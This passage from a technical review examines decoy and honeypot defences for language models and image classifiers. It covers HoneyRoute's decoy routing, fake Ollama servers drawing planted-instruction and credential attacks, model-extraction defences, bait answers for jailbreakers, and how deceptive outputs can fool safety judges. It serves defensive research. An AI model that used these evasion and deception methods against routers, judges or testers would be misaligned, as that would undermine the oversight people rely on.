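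Jin had chosen the thresholds on those same conversations, so a second experiment set them on one group of conversations and tested them on another. The tracker now combined the trend rule with a stricter limit for single turns. It caught all 35 attacks and flagged two of 25 harmless conversations. It also caught 42 of 43 attacks written by another language model, which was instructed to evade the tracker by escalating slowly or alternating between advance and retreat.

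Timing is a weakness of this approach. In the first experiment, a version of the trend rule that ran during the conversation acted before the final harmful request in only six of the 14 attacks. Until the rule acts, the attacker is using the real model, so the decoy has to take over mid-conversation without a noticeable change. The fidelity test compared answers to separate requests and didn't cover this handover.

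### Learning from trapped sessions

The defender is supposed to turn recorded sessions into "fingerprints" of the attacker's tactics, aims and timing, then use them to retrain the router. Jin updated the router daily for three days, but its accuracy on the main test set didn't change.

The measured improvement came from correcting false alarms. The router had diverted nine of 30 legitimate questions about computer security, such as how to strengthen a firewall. A second classifier, which could overrule the router when the router's score was borderline, cut this to one without missing more attacks. But Jin trained that classifier on 37 new harmless questions and 40 known attacks, to simulate what the loop might do. The experiment doesn't show that sessions from the decoy make the router better at catching attackers. With the traffic in the base-rate example, labelling every diverted session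 as an attack would train the router to divert more honest users.

Fingerprints were moderately useful for tracing attackers. Given a reworded attack, the system picked the right source out of 30 campaigns 56.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% for guessing. With 150 campaigns, it was right 25% of the time. When it judged whether two requests came from the same campaign, only about one in ten of the links it made was correct. An analyst could use it to list suspects, but not to identify an attacker.

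### Absorbing a flood of requests

Attackers may also want to overload a service or run up its costs. In a stress test, Jin sent 150 flooding requests together with 100 harmless ones. The router diverted all 150 flooding requests, and the real model processed 15,351 tokens instead of 708,077, a reduction of 97.8%.

Much of that work moved to the replica. The replica has 9 billion parameters and the real model has 8 billion, so using the replica saves little if any computation. Honest users' median wait rose from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds. The scripted decoy would need far less computation, but this test used the replica.

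HoneyRoute's cost formula also shows why savings during a flood may not carry over to ordinary traffic. If the router diverts a share q of all requests, the system saves money only when

cost of a decoy answer + (cost of routing one request / q) < cost of a real answer

Suppose the decoy's answers are free and routing each request costs 1% as much as a real answer. The system must then divert more than 1% of all traffic to save money. If only 0.1% of requests are malicious, a perfect router would lose money, and an imperfect router that saved money would do so mainly by sending honest users' requests to the decoy.

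HoneyRoute is the most complete published test of routing to a decoy model among the systems described here, but the evidence is narrow. It comes from one independent researcher, Jin, and the router, real model and replica all belong to the SingGuard family. Jin lists model extraction as a threat but didn't test it or check whether jailbreaks developed on the replica also work on the real model.

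### Who visits a fake model server

Routing requests to a decoy is worthwhile only if attackers come and stay long enough to reveal something. Two research groups have put fake model servers on the internet to see who would visit. These servers have no legitimate use, which removes most of the base-rate problem, although harmless research scanners also visit them.

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four decoy servers that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines. Two were in a commercial cloud and two on a university network, and together they recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses in 84 days. In about 79% of the interactions, visitors only asked what software or models the server had. Visitors also sent about 56,000 requests to use a model, but only 19 of the prompts were openly harmful tests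 of its safeguards, such as a request for a methamphetamine recipe.

Some visitors were hostile. They tried to read private files, install software that mines cryptocurrency, and create altered models under the names of well-known ones. One group of 27 requests was an attempt to plant instructions that would make a model ask its users for bitcoin.

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) imitated 14 AI services on one server and recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in eight weeks. The first probes arrived within hours, and 71% of the addresses sent only one request. In the most serious attack, three addresses sent 601 requests carrying a program designed to search a server for passwords and cloud credentials.

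Nobody used any of InferD's planted credentials. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that they hadn't put the credentials where thieves would find them, so the result is weak evidence of how attackers respond to bait. It does show that a lure like the one Younis proposed needs active distribution, since tokens left on the decoy itself may attract no one.

InferD draws its answers from prepared pools instead of running a model. It has 40 to 60 variants for a typical text request and changes details such as token counts each time. Hammouchi and Lenzini considered putting a real model behind the server but decided against it because a model costs money to run, its response times vary in ways that attackers can measure, and its changing answers make the records harder to analyse. It would also give attackers a working model to jailbreak and exploit. HoneyRoute's replica has this last problem unless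 the defender makes its harmful answers false.

A visitor can expose a decoy that has no model behind it by asking a question with a checkable answer. Hammouchi and Lenzini expect only a small minority of visitors to do this, but the Ollama servers received many such questions. About 60% of the 52,994 requests to their main text-generation address were simple sums, and another 1,536 asked the server to reverse a string of characters, which was different nearly every time. Elzer and colleagues think that these prompts check whether a server works or identify its model. A fixed pool of answers would usually fail such a check. A few busy scanners may have sent most of the sums, so the share of visitors who test a server this way could still be small.

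Two of the four Ollama servers were more realistic. They kept track of earlier requests in a session, worked out sums and repeated words on demand. The traffic was mostly automated, and the added realism made only a modest difference to it. The more realistic pair attracted 1,859 addresses, compared with 1,799 for the simpler pair, and 68.6% of its visitors returned, compared with 62.6%.

These visitors were mainly looking for free computing power, stolen credentials or badly secured software. Someone trying to jailbreak a particular commercial model would have no reason to visit an unknown server. The two studies therefore show that exposed AI servers attract attacks, but not how jailbreakers would behave inside a decoy like HoneyRoute's.

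### Open rerouting by AI developers

Large AI developers already send some flagged requests to a different model, but they tell users about it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes this for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Automated monitors look for suspicious cybersecurity activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in that field. When OpenAI wrote the page, its command-line tool notified users of the switch, and its other products were due to do the same. Request logs also show which model answered. Users whose legitimate work triggers the monitors can report the mistake or verify their identity to regain access.

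Anthropic also switches models when requests to its Fable models are flagged. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged requests about biology go to Claude Opus 5 and those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. If the user has turned switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, software developers have to opt in to switching, and the response again names the model. Later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour.

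Open rerouting protects by sending suspicious requests to a less capable model, so the substitute, unlike a decoy, doesn't have to pass for the original. An attacker who jailbreaks Opus 4.8 still doesn't get the stronger model's help.

Honest users also fare better when they know their request has been rerouted. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and many harmless ones went to a weaker model. In August 2026 a more precise classifier cut these switches by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Users who could see the switch could complain, rephrase the question or choose another model, but users whom HoneyRoute diverts by mistake can't, because they don't know they have been diverted.

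Anthropic briefly used a hidden safeguard to limit Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. The model's documentation described the safeguard at launch in June 2026. In a passage that software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Anthropic explained that Fable 5 would still handle these requests rather than pass them to a second model. The system would make the model less effective, for example by modifying the prompt or its internal activations, and wouldn't tell the user. As with a decoy, users would have mistaken a weakened system for the real one.

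AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and it withdrew the policy within days (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Flagged requests of this kind now switch openly to an Opus model. Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because attackers can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be ready sooner and cover a narrower set of requests, with very few false positives (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and apologised.

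The reasoning is sound up to a point, since an attacker can learn from every visible switch which wording triggered the classifier. Anthropic now leaves the result visible and makes probing more expensive by charging for some refused requests even when the model has produced no output. These include requests about biology and requests that try to extract the model's reasoning. Requests that try to extract the reasoning also don't get a substitute model.

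## False answers for attackers who copy or probe a model

An attacker who has no suitable surrogate can train one on the real model's answers, as Papernot and colleagues did. If enough of those answers are wrong, the surrogate learns the wrong task, and attacks prepared on it should transfer to the real model less often. Some defenders also give misleading answers to people trying to jailbreak a chatbot, so that the attackers can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. In both cases, the defender has to mislead attackers without misleading honest users or safety testers.

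### Wrong answers to unusual queries

An attacker who lacks the defender's training data has to query the model with something else, such as photographs of cats for a classifier of dog breeds. Classifiers tend to be less confident about such images. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, used this to decide who gets a wrong answer:

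1. Train the real model, f, on its ordinary task. Also show it unrelated images and train it to spread its probability evenly over all the classes for those.
2. Train a second model, f̂, on the same task, but penalise it for giving the correct answer.
3. For each query x, find y_max, the highest probability that f gives to any class. A low value marks the query as unusual.
4. Return a blend of the two models' answers:

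y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + α f̂(x), where α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(y_max − τ)))

The threshold τ separates usual from unusual queries, and ν sets how sharply the blend changes around it. With ν = 1,000, the value they used, the formula is practically a switch. If τ is 0.9, a query with a confidence of 0.91 gets the true answer and one with 0.89 gets the wrong model's answer.

In the best case, adaptive misinformation cut the accuracy of the attacker's copy by 40% and the accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. Kariyappa and Qureshi compared it with *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy et al., 2020), an earlier defence that alters the answers to mislead the attacker's training. On a task with 17 kinds of flower, the copy was 63.6% accurate under the earlier defence and 14.3% accurate under adaptive misinformation. Both defences substantially reduced the real model's accuracy for honest users, from 98.2%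 to about 91%.

The earlier defence did worse because its altered answers still resembled the true ones. On two tasks, the copy remained about 50% accurate even when the alterations were so large that the service was always wrong. The wrong model's answers don't reveal the true ones in this way. But adaptive misinformation had little or no advantage against the step-by-step surrogate attack when the attacker used only the top label from each answer.

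Kariyappa and Qureshi measured the copy's accuracy, not how well attacks transferred from it. The two can differ widely, since Papernot and colleagues' mediocre surrogates still produced attacks that usually worked. A copy with 14.3% accuracy is probably too poor to produce such attacks, but results for copies of intermediate accuracy are hard to predict. The defence also assumes that the attacker can't get ordinary images of the right kind, for which the service returns true answers.

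An honest user who submits an unusual photograph would normally get a low-confidence answer, which warns them that it may be wrong. This defence gives them a wrong answer instead. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest making the real and decoy models give equally confident answers so that attackers can't use confidence to pick out the true ones, but this would also remove the warning for honest users.

### A weakness planted in the copy

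Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *HoneypotNet*, let the attacker train an accurate copy but plant a weakness in it. The weakness is a small patch that makes the copy give an answer of the defender's choice, whatever else the image shows. The attacker's queries never contain the patch, so the weakness has to reach the copy through changes in the probabilities that the service returns for ordinary images. The defender prepares these changes as follows:

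1. Replace the last layer of the real model, F, with a new "honeypot layer", H.
2. Imitate the attacker by training a small shadow model on the honeypot layer's answers. The images come from a collection of 5,000 unrelated to the attacker's.
3. Search for a patch, δ, that makes the shadow model give the chosen answer, t, on any image.
4. Adjust the honeypot layer to reduce L(H(x), F(x)) + L(H(x + δ), t). The first term keeps its answers to ordinary images close to the original ones. The second makes it respond to the patch.
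5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 30 rounds.

Transfer helps the defender here, because a patch found on the shadow model should also work on a copy that the defender never sees. Wang and colleagues tested copies made by five extraction methods with 30,000 queries each. The patch produced the chosen answer on 57% to 92% of images, depending on the method and dataset. When the copy had a different architecture from the real model, the rate ranged from 52% to 97%.

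The patch can also help the defender prove theft. Copies of an undefended model gave the chosen answer for fewer than 2% of patched images from other classes, while copies of the defended model did so for at least 52%.

HoneypotNet damages a surrogate much less. One common extraction method produced a copy that was 82.3% accurate on CIFAR-10 with the defence and 83.0% without it. That method's largest loss was on a set of 256 object types, where accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.0%. Attacks prepared on such copies may therefore transfer about as well as before, although Wang and colleagues did not test this. Surrogates of Shan and colleagues' model inherited its trapdoor, and attacks prepared on HoneypotNet copies might similarly drift towards the patch. The defender could then look for signs of it.

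The patch may also put the service itself at risk. The fourth step trains the deployed model to respond to the patch, so an attacker who discovered it on the copy might be able to use it on the original. In the researchers' tests, patches wider than six pixels also began to affect the victim model.

### True facts that waste the attacker's queries

Knowledge Trap, a defence proposed in *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026), gives suspected copiers of a language model true but useless facts instead of false answers. It targets attackers whose software picks names and terms out of each answer, then queries the model about those least familiar to the copy.

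For each field, such as medicine or finance, Dai and Dong used a language model to write 1,500 questions and answers on obscure subjects such as humoral pathology, the obsolete theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. They kept only items that hardly improved a test model's performance on real tasks. Every answer mentions at least three other planted subjects, which leads the attacker's software to more of them.

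The system gives each question a suspicion score that rises with the question's length, its use of words such as "define" and "explain", and the number of questions in the session. If the score exceeds 0.6, the system still answers the question but adds a sentence that mentions a planted subject. If the attacker's software then sends a question about that subject, the system answers from the planted collection.

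After 500 queries to GPT-4.1, a copy made without the defence agreed with the original on 62.3% of medical exam questions, and a copy made under the defence agreed on 54.1%. Average agreement over five tests in medicine, finance and law fell from 44.0% to 37.8% with the defence. An attacker could recover some of the loss by asking more questions, but even with 1,000 queries, the defended figure for medicine was 57.2%, below the 62.3% reached with 500 queries and no defence.

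Wasting most of an attacker's queries does not make the copy useless. In one set of tests, three quarters of the attacker's 500 queries went to planted subjects, but the copy's agreement with GPT-4.1 fell by only about eight points. Apparently, either the remaining quarter taught the copy much of what it could learn, or the copy already agreed with GPT-4.1 on many questions before the attack.

The defence had almost no effect on attackers who worked through a fixed list of questions. Angell and colleagues used such a list in the distillation experiment that made jailbreaks transfer better. An attacker could also divide the questions among several sessions to keep the suspicion score low. With 20 sessions, agreement fell by only 1.1 points (standard deviation 1.4), so the defence may have had no effect.

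This method does little harm to honest users, because a false alarm gives them only an irrelevant sentence. Dai and Dong checked 8,242 ordinary exam questions one at a time, and none triggered the system. Among simulated heavy users, 95% of the scores were no higher than 0.57, which is close to the threshold.

The scoring formula may be harder to use in practice because one term divides the number of questions asked so far by the attacker's total budget, which a real defender wouldn't know. The published settings also seem inconsistent with the results. If the keyword signal is at most 1, the score without that term can't exceed 0.5, so an attacker with a budget of 500 would need to ask about 70 questions to reach 0.6, but Dai and Dong report that the system reacted at the fifth question.

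### Misleading replies to jailbreakers

Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot learns from each reply how to word the next prompt. HoneyRoute sends suspected attackers to another model, but a defender can also keep them in the same conversation and change the replies. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) describes this second approach. A filter rewrites the real model's answer to remove steps, quantities and other details that someone could act on. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters then adds a question that seems to offer progress and invites the user to explain what they want to do next. A judge model checks the user's messages for signs of harmful intent.

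An honest user would probably take the added question as an ordinary request for clarification, so this bait is fairly harmless. The filter could do more harm by removing details that the user needs.

The system succeeded 98.05% of the time against an automated attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns, compared with 19.96% for GPT-4o's own safeguards. But the test set contained no harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would have scored 100%. Wu and colleagues describe the work as a very simple preprint and promise larger tests.

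Their measure of bait quality has a flaw too. It combines a score A, which is 0 if the user follows the bait and 1 if they ignore it, with a score F, which is 0 for a safe reply and 1 for a complete recipe. Low values are good for both, and the combined score is their harmonic mean:

2AF / (A + F)

A harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller number, so a reply with A = 0.01 and F = 1 would score about 0.02. That is an excellent score, even though the reply contains a full recipe. Wu and colleagues report low averages for both parts (0.08 each), so this flaw doesn't explain their result, but it would make the score a poor target for training.

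*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides the deception among four language-model agents. One delays the attacker with vague replies, and another writes long, technical-sounding answers that suggest a jailbreak is close. A third coordinates the replies, and the fourth records the attacker's tactics. Li and colleagues tested it on 100 scripted attacks of three to ten turns and compared it with four defences that work by changing the prompt.

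| Model | Attacks that succeeded: best other defence | Attacks that succeeded: HoneyTrap | Attackers "misled": best other defence | Attackers "misled": HoneyTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.4% | 6.4% | 24.3% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4 | 11.8% | 5.7% | 27.6% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 14.0% | 28.6% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.4% | 9.4% | 32.0% | 67.0% |

*Averages over seven kinds of attack, from Li and colleagues.*

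The models are now old, and the last two columns measure less than their name implies. Judge models rated each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful). A conversation counted as misled if at least one reply scored exactly 2, and as a successful attack if at least one scored 4 or more, so the same conversation could count as both. The measure is based only on the replies, and nobody checked whether a person, or an attack program that adapts to the replies, would believe them.

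HoneyTrap also aims to use up attackers' resources. With GPT-3.5, conversations under HoneyTrap used 39% to 62% more tokens than those under the other defences. Li and colleagues count this as a burden on the attacker, but the defender has to generate the longer replies and run the extra agents. Each exchange takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds.

The evidence on how the system affects honest users is incomplete. On 100 harmless conversations, average helpfulness scores ranged from 7.06 for Llama to 8.39 for GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues conclude that the system doesn't reduce quality, but their table has no scores for the same models without it.

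### Training the model to fail uselessly

Simko and colleagues train the model itself to give bait answers that look harmful but are useless, so the defence needs no detector or extra agents. In short form, their preference loss is −log sigmoid(β(Δ − m)), where Δ is the useless answer's average log-probability per token minus the useful answer's. Standard preference training would first subtract the original model's Δ. Simko and colleagues omit this step because the original model assigns very low probability to the bait, which is often nonsense.

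In an invented example, Δ is −1.5 in the original model and −0.5 after some training, with β = 2 and m = 0.5. The standard method subtracts the original value, which gives an improvement of 1.0 and a loss of only 0.31. Training then has little left to correct, even though the model still favours the useful answer. Without the subtraction, the loss is 2.13, and training continues to make the useless answer more likely.

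The researchers attacked the trained models with another language model that learned from experience to write better jailbreaks. They added the bait to two defences. One makes harmful answers unlikely, and the other, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal representation of harmful content. HarmBench and WildGuard are common automated judges. The stronger judge is GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a reasoning model that the researchers told to look for answers of practical use.

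| Model and defence | HarmBench | WildGuard | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, likelihood | 75.1% → 54.6% | 96.6% → 92.7% | 58.1% → 32.2% |
| Llama-3, circuit breaking | 38.1% → 46.8% | 98.0% → 95.6% | 12.7% → 20.0% |
| Qwen-3, likelihood | 70.7% → 40.5% | 89.8% → 80.5% | 59.5% → 39.0% |
| Qwen-3, circuit breaking | 65.4% → 53.2% | 97.1% → 93.7% | 44.4% → 8.3% |

*Attack success rates without and with the bait, from Simko and colleagues.*

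Across the main tests, success rates fell by an average of 38% when measured with the stronger judge and 5% with WildGuard. This roughly fits the method's aim, which is to make answers less useful rather than less alarming. But part of the improvement came from refusals. In the last row's setting, human raters classed 57% of the answers as refusals with the bait, up from 25% without it.

Pushing the preference harder did not always help. In a separate test, the researchers attacked models with the likelihood defence by adjusting the numerical vectors that represent the prompt:

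| Strength of preference | Success under HarmBench | Usable share of successes | Usable answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 58.1% | 34% |
| Weak | 54.7% | 46.5% | 25% |
| Medium | 59.5% | 47.1% | 28% |
| Strong | 66.4% | 43.2% | 29% |

*Results from Simko and colleagues. The last column multiplies the two before it.*

The strongest preference made successful attacks the least useful but also more frequent, so the weakest preference left the fewest usable answers overall.

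The bait also has to resemble what it replaces. Simko and colleagues made four sets of bait, from obvious nonsense to answers that looked almost practical. When they trained Llama-3 on the nonsense, the stronger judge rated every answer that HarmBench had flagged as usable. With the most convincing bait, the share was 47%. But the stronger judge also rated 76% of that bait as usable, compared with 14.5% of the nonsense, so a defender may have to train the model on answers that are partly useful to attackers. With Qwen-3, however, the share stayed around 70% to 80% for all four sets.

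The method often failed against attackers who used access to the model's internals to train a short prefix of vectors on thousands of genuinely harmful answers. Adding the bait raised the attackers' average success rate in three of four such tests, including from 77% to 92% for Llama-3 with circuit breaking. In the fourth test, on Qwen-3 with circuit breaking, it lowered the rate from 77% to 53%.

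### False answers and safety testing

Safety testers use the same automated judges as attackers, so bait that fools those judges will mislead testers too. A tester who ran HarmBench on Qwen-3 with circuit breaking and bait would conclude that more than half of the attacks succeeded, while one who used the stronger judge would put the figure at 8%. The choice of judge can even determine whether a change appears to make the model safer. In another test of the same defence, adding the bait raised the measured attack success rate from 73% to 95% under WildGuard but lowered it from 6% to 2% under the stronger judge.

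The opposite error may be more dangerous. Testers who come to expect bait may dismiss an alarming answer that would really work. The average correlation between pairs of ordinary judges was 0.57 on genuinely harmful answers and 0.37 on the bait, so combining several judges helps less than usual.

The problem also occurs in models that developers haven't trained in this way. According to Simko and colleagues, *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov et al., 2026) shows that deceptive answers can fool safety judges, but that linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, can still detect the deception. Developers can use these probes on their own models, but outside testers who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't.

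Simko and colleagues answer this objection by designing their training to still favour refusal over bait. They also aim to reduce the number of answers that judges flag, and do not accept more flagged answers even if those answers are less useful. They warn that training a model to get past judges could make it easier to attack or cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely.

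The researchers used TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, to check whether the model had become less honest in general. Scores rose in 11 of 12 comparisons and fell by 1.8 points in the other. This is reassuring about everyday questions, but the test doesn't cover harmless questions that resemble attacks, where the training is most likely to cause false answers. If the model mistook their questions for attacks, a nurse asking about overdoses or an engineer asking about malware might get a confident, false answer, whereas after a refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere.

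Developers could reduce the harm to testers by telling them about the bait and recommending a judge that recognises it. This would weaken the protection, since attackers could use the same judge. Anyone can already download the GPT-OSS-Safeguard model.

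## What remains of the protection when the attacker knows about the decoy

A decoy works best against attackers who don't know about it. Researchers have published most of the decoy designs described here, so a sensible attacker will at least suspect that one is in use. The defender then has to work out which secrets still protect the real model and whether attackers can practise on the decoy.

### Secrets that a defender can keep

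In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a design makes an attack harder, because the attacker first has to find out how the system works. They object to secrecy as the main protection, because somebody else may find the hidden flaws. The same objection applies to a separate decoy, because it leaves all the real model's weaknesses in place.

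Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply Kerckhoffs' principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even if attackers can only send queries. A defender may still keep a small secret, much like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot extract it through queries. A random number drawn afresh for each input qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker who knows what the output would be without the vector can recover the vector by subtraction.

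Some defences assume that the attacker knows the algorithm but not the key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a public algorithm that transforms each image with a secret key before the classifier receives it. If the key leaks, the defender retrains the model with a new key. Shumailov and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs for their keyed networks. They concede that an attacker who can query one copy can still build adversarial examples for it, but rely on the key to stop those examples from working on other copies.

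After Carlini broke the trapdoor detector, a secret random choice of neurons was added to it. This secret is easy to replace, but Bryniarski and colleagues still evaded the detector when they had full access to it. Their result shows that the detector fails if the choice of neurons leaks, but not that an attacker could discover that choice.

| Secret | Can the defender replace it? | Can an attacker discover it? |
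|---|---|---|
| Key for transforming images | Yes, by retraining the model | The designers argue not, though an attacker can guess |
| Neurons that the trapdoor detector compares | Yes, at any time | Unknown |
| Trapdoor signature | Yes, by training new trapdoors | Yes, by averaging the activations from standard attacks |
| Existence of a decoy | No, except by removing the decoy | Probably, by comparing answers |

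A defender could disclose that a decoy exists and hide only which requests go to it. Attackers would then have to check whether each apparent success came from the decoy, which would take time even if most of their successes were real. This approach is untested, and it would give honest users the same doubts about the answers they receive.

Attackers who adapt to a defence usually beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

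### Hiding whether a model is defended

Some evidence favours secrecy. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the value of hiding whether a model has any defence against adversarial examples. They ran nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, using 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. The defended classifiers came from the public collection RobustBench. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

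| Surrogate | Target | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | +71.4 | +33.3 |
| Defended | Undefended | +19.3 | +7.1 |
| Undefended | Defended | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| Defended | Defended | +8.1 | +4.0 |

*Increase in the target's error rate, in percentage points, averaged over nine attacks, from Fenaux and colleagues.*

Attackers did best when the surrogate matched the target, defended or undefended. Any defended surrogate would work against a defended target, since a surrogate's robustness didn't reliably predict how well its attacks transferred. These results partly conflict with *Defense That Attacks*, which found that hardened surrogates were also better against ordinary targets. But the models in that study were only mildly hardened, and its attacks on ImageNet photographs used a budget four times as large.

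Fenaux and colleagues measured how much secrecy helps the defender by treating the choice of model as a game. The defender picks a defended or an undefended model, the attacker picks a defended or an undefended surrogate, and the attacker's score is the target's error rate. If neither knows the other's choice, the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. If the defender reveals the choice, the attacker moves second and can match it. The difference between the attacker's scores in the two versions is how much the defender loses by disclosing the choice.

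For one attack, VNI-FGSM, the scores on ImageNet were:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces a defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and scores 36.41%. Suppose instead that the defender secretly uses an undefended model with probability u. The attacker's expected score is then

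58.16u + 30.01(1 − u) with an undefended surrogate, and

34.84u + 36.41(1 − u) with a defended one.

The two are equal, at 36.07%, when u is about 0.215. Occasionally using an undefended model helps the defender because it penalises attackers who always use a defended surrogate. Secrecy therefore improves the defender's result by 0.34 percentage points.

Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that hiding a model's defences can benefit the defender, and their results support this, but the benefit is very small. Allowing the attacker to use defended surrogates at all raised the expected error rate by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet, so preparing for an attacker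 who uses the right surrogate helps a defender far more than hoping the attacker picks a different one.

The defender's loss from disclosure also depends on what it discloses. In this game, a defender who discloses must commit to one kind of model. But because the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, the defender could publish the probabilities of a random strategy without losing anything, as long as each draw stays secret. An attacker who knew that the ImageNet model was undefended 21.5% of the time would still have no reply that scored more than 36.07%. The defender can replace a draw that leaks, so even this argument for secrecy fits Kerckhoffs' principle.

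In the game, the attacker gets only one attempt. An attacker who could send many requests might work out which kind of model was answering, unless the defender drew a model again for each request. The study didn't include decoys, so it doesn't show how much a defender gains by hiding a decoy.

### Decoys as practice grounds

A decoy that attackers know about could be worse than no decoy if attacks developed on it also work on the real model. Angell and colleagues found that training one model on another's harmless answers made jailbreaks transfer better between them. A defender who trains a decoy this way to make it convincing may therefore give attackers a better surrogate than they could easily make themselves. This is an inference, because the experiment concerned copies made by attackers. Attacks may transfer well even without this training if the decoy comes from the real model's family,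 since such models often share training data and some are distilled from the same base model.

HoneyRoute uses a replica as a decoy, but Jin reports no transfer figures for it. The best available measurements are for images. Bernhard and colleagues compared their luring network with an otherwise identical network trained only to copy the real model's confidence scores.

| Dataset and budget | Both correct, copying | Both correct, luring | Attacks that fool the real model, copying | Attacks that fool the real model, luring |
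|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.7% | 96.9% | 57% | 31% |
| SVHN, 0.03 | 90.7% | 91.7% | 59% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 83.4% | 82.2% | 85% | 70% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 64.7% | 61.4% | 77% | 60% |

*"Both correct" is the share of ordinary images that the decoy and the real model both classify correctly. The last two columns cover the strongest transfer attack and are calculated from the accuracies that Bernhard and colleagues report.*

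Luring changed agreement on ordinary images by one to three percentage points but reduced transfer by 15 to 40 points. A defender can therefore lower transfer substantially without making the decoy much less faithful, although most attacks still transferred on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Bernhard and colleagues also tried using a version of the real model with trapdoors as the decoy. Attackers could study this version while the original stayed hidden. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03, the original kept 58% accuracy against attacks prepared on the trapdoored decoy, compared with 30% for luring. On SVHN, luring did better, with 81% accuracy compared with 48% for the trapdoored decoy.

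Transfer was much stronger in the other direction, from the original to the trapdoored version, where Shan and colleagues had found almost none. Bernhard's team counted any wrong answer as a success and used several methods designed for transfer, which probably explains why the two results differ. This asymmetry helps a defender who uses the trapdoored model as the decoy, since only transfer from the decoy to the real model does harm.

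None of the language-model decoys described here has a comparable result. Separate weaknesses are also harder to define for text, because a jailbreak in ordinary language may work on many models for the same reason.

### An illustrative sum

A rough calculation shows how much transfer could matter. Suppose a router diverts a share d of attacks to a decoy. An attack that isn't diverted succeeds with probability p. Every diverted attacker eventually finds something that works on the decoy and later tries it on the real model. It gets past the router with probability q and then works on the real model with probability t, the transfer rate. The attacker's overall chance of success is

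(1 − d)p + dqt

Let d = 0.92, close to the share that HoneyRoute's router caught in its main test, and use invented values of p = 0.5 and q = 0.1. The first term is 0.08 × 0.5 = 4%, which is also the success rate under plain blocking, where the system refuses flagged requests and the attacker gives up. The decoy raises the total to 4.5% if the transfer rate is 0.05, and to 11.4%, nearly three times the rate under plain blocking, if the transfer rate is 0.8.

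| Chance of getting past the router later (q) | Transfer rate 0.05 | Transfer rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 11.4% |
| 100% | 8.6% | 77.6% |

*Attacker's chance of success with d = 0.92 and p = 0.5. Plain blocking gives 4%.*

The first row uses the result of Jin's evasion test, in which one attack in 40 got past the router after rewording. A low value is plausible if attackers change their prompts little, because the router had flagged every prompt they refined on the decoy. The last row applies if the attacker can reach the real model without going through the router, such as through another company's service that runs the same model. The attacker's success then depends almost entirely on the decoy's transfer rate.

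The sum can never show an advantage for a decoy, because it only adds to the 4%. Any advantage has to come from effects the sum omits.

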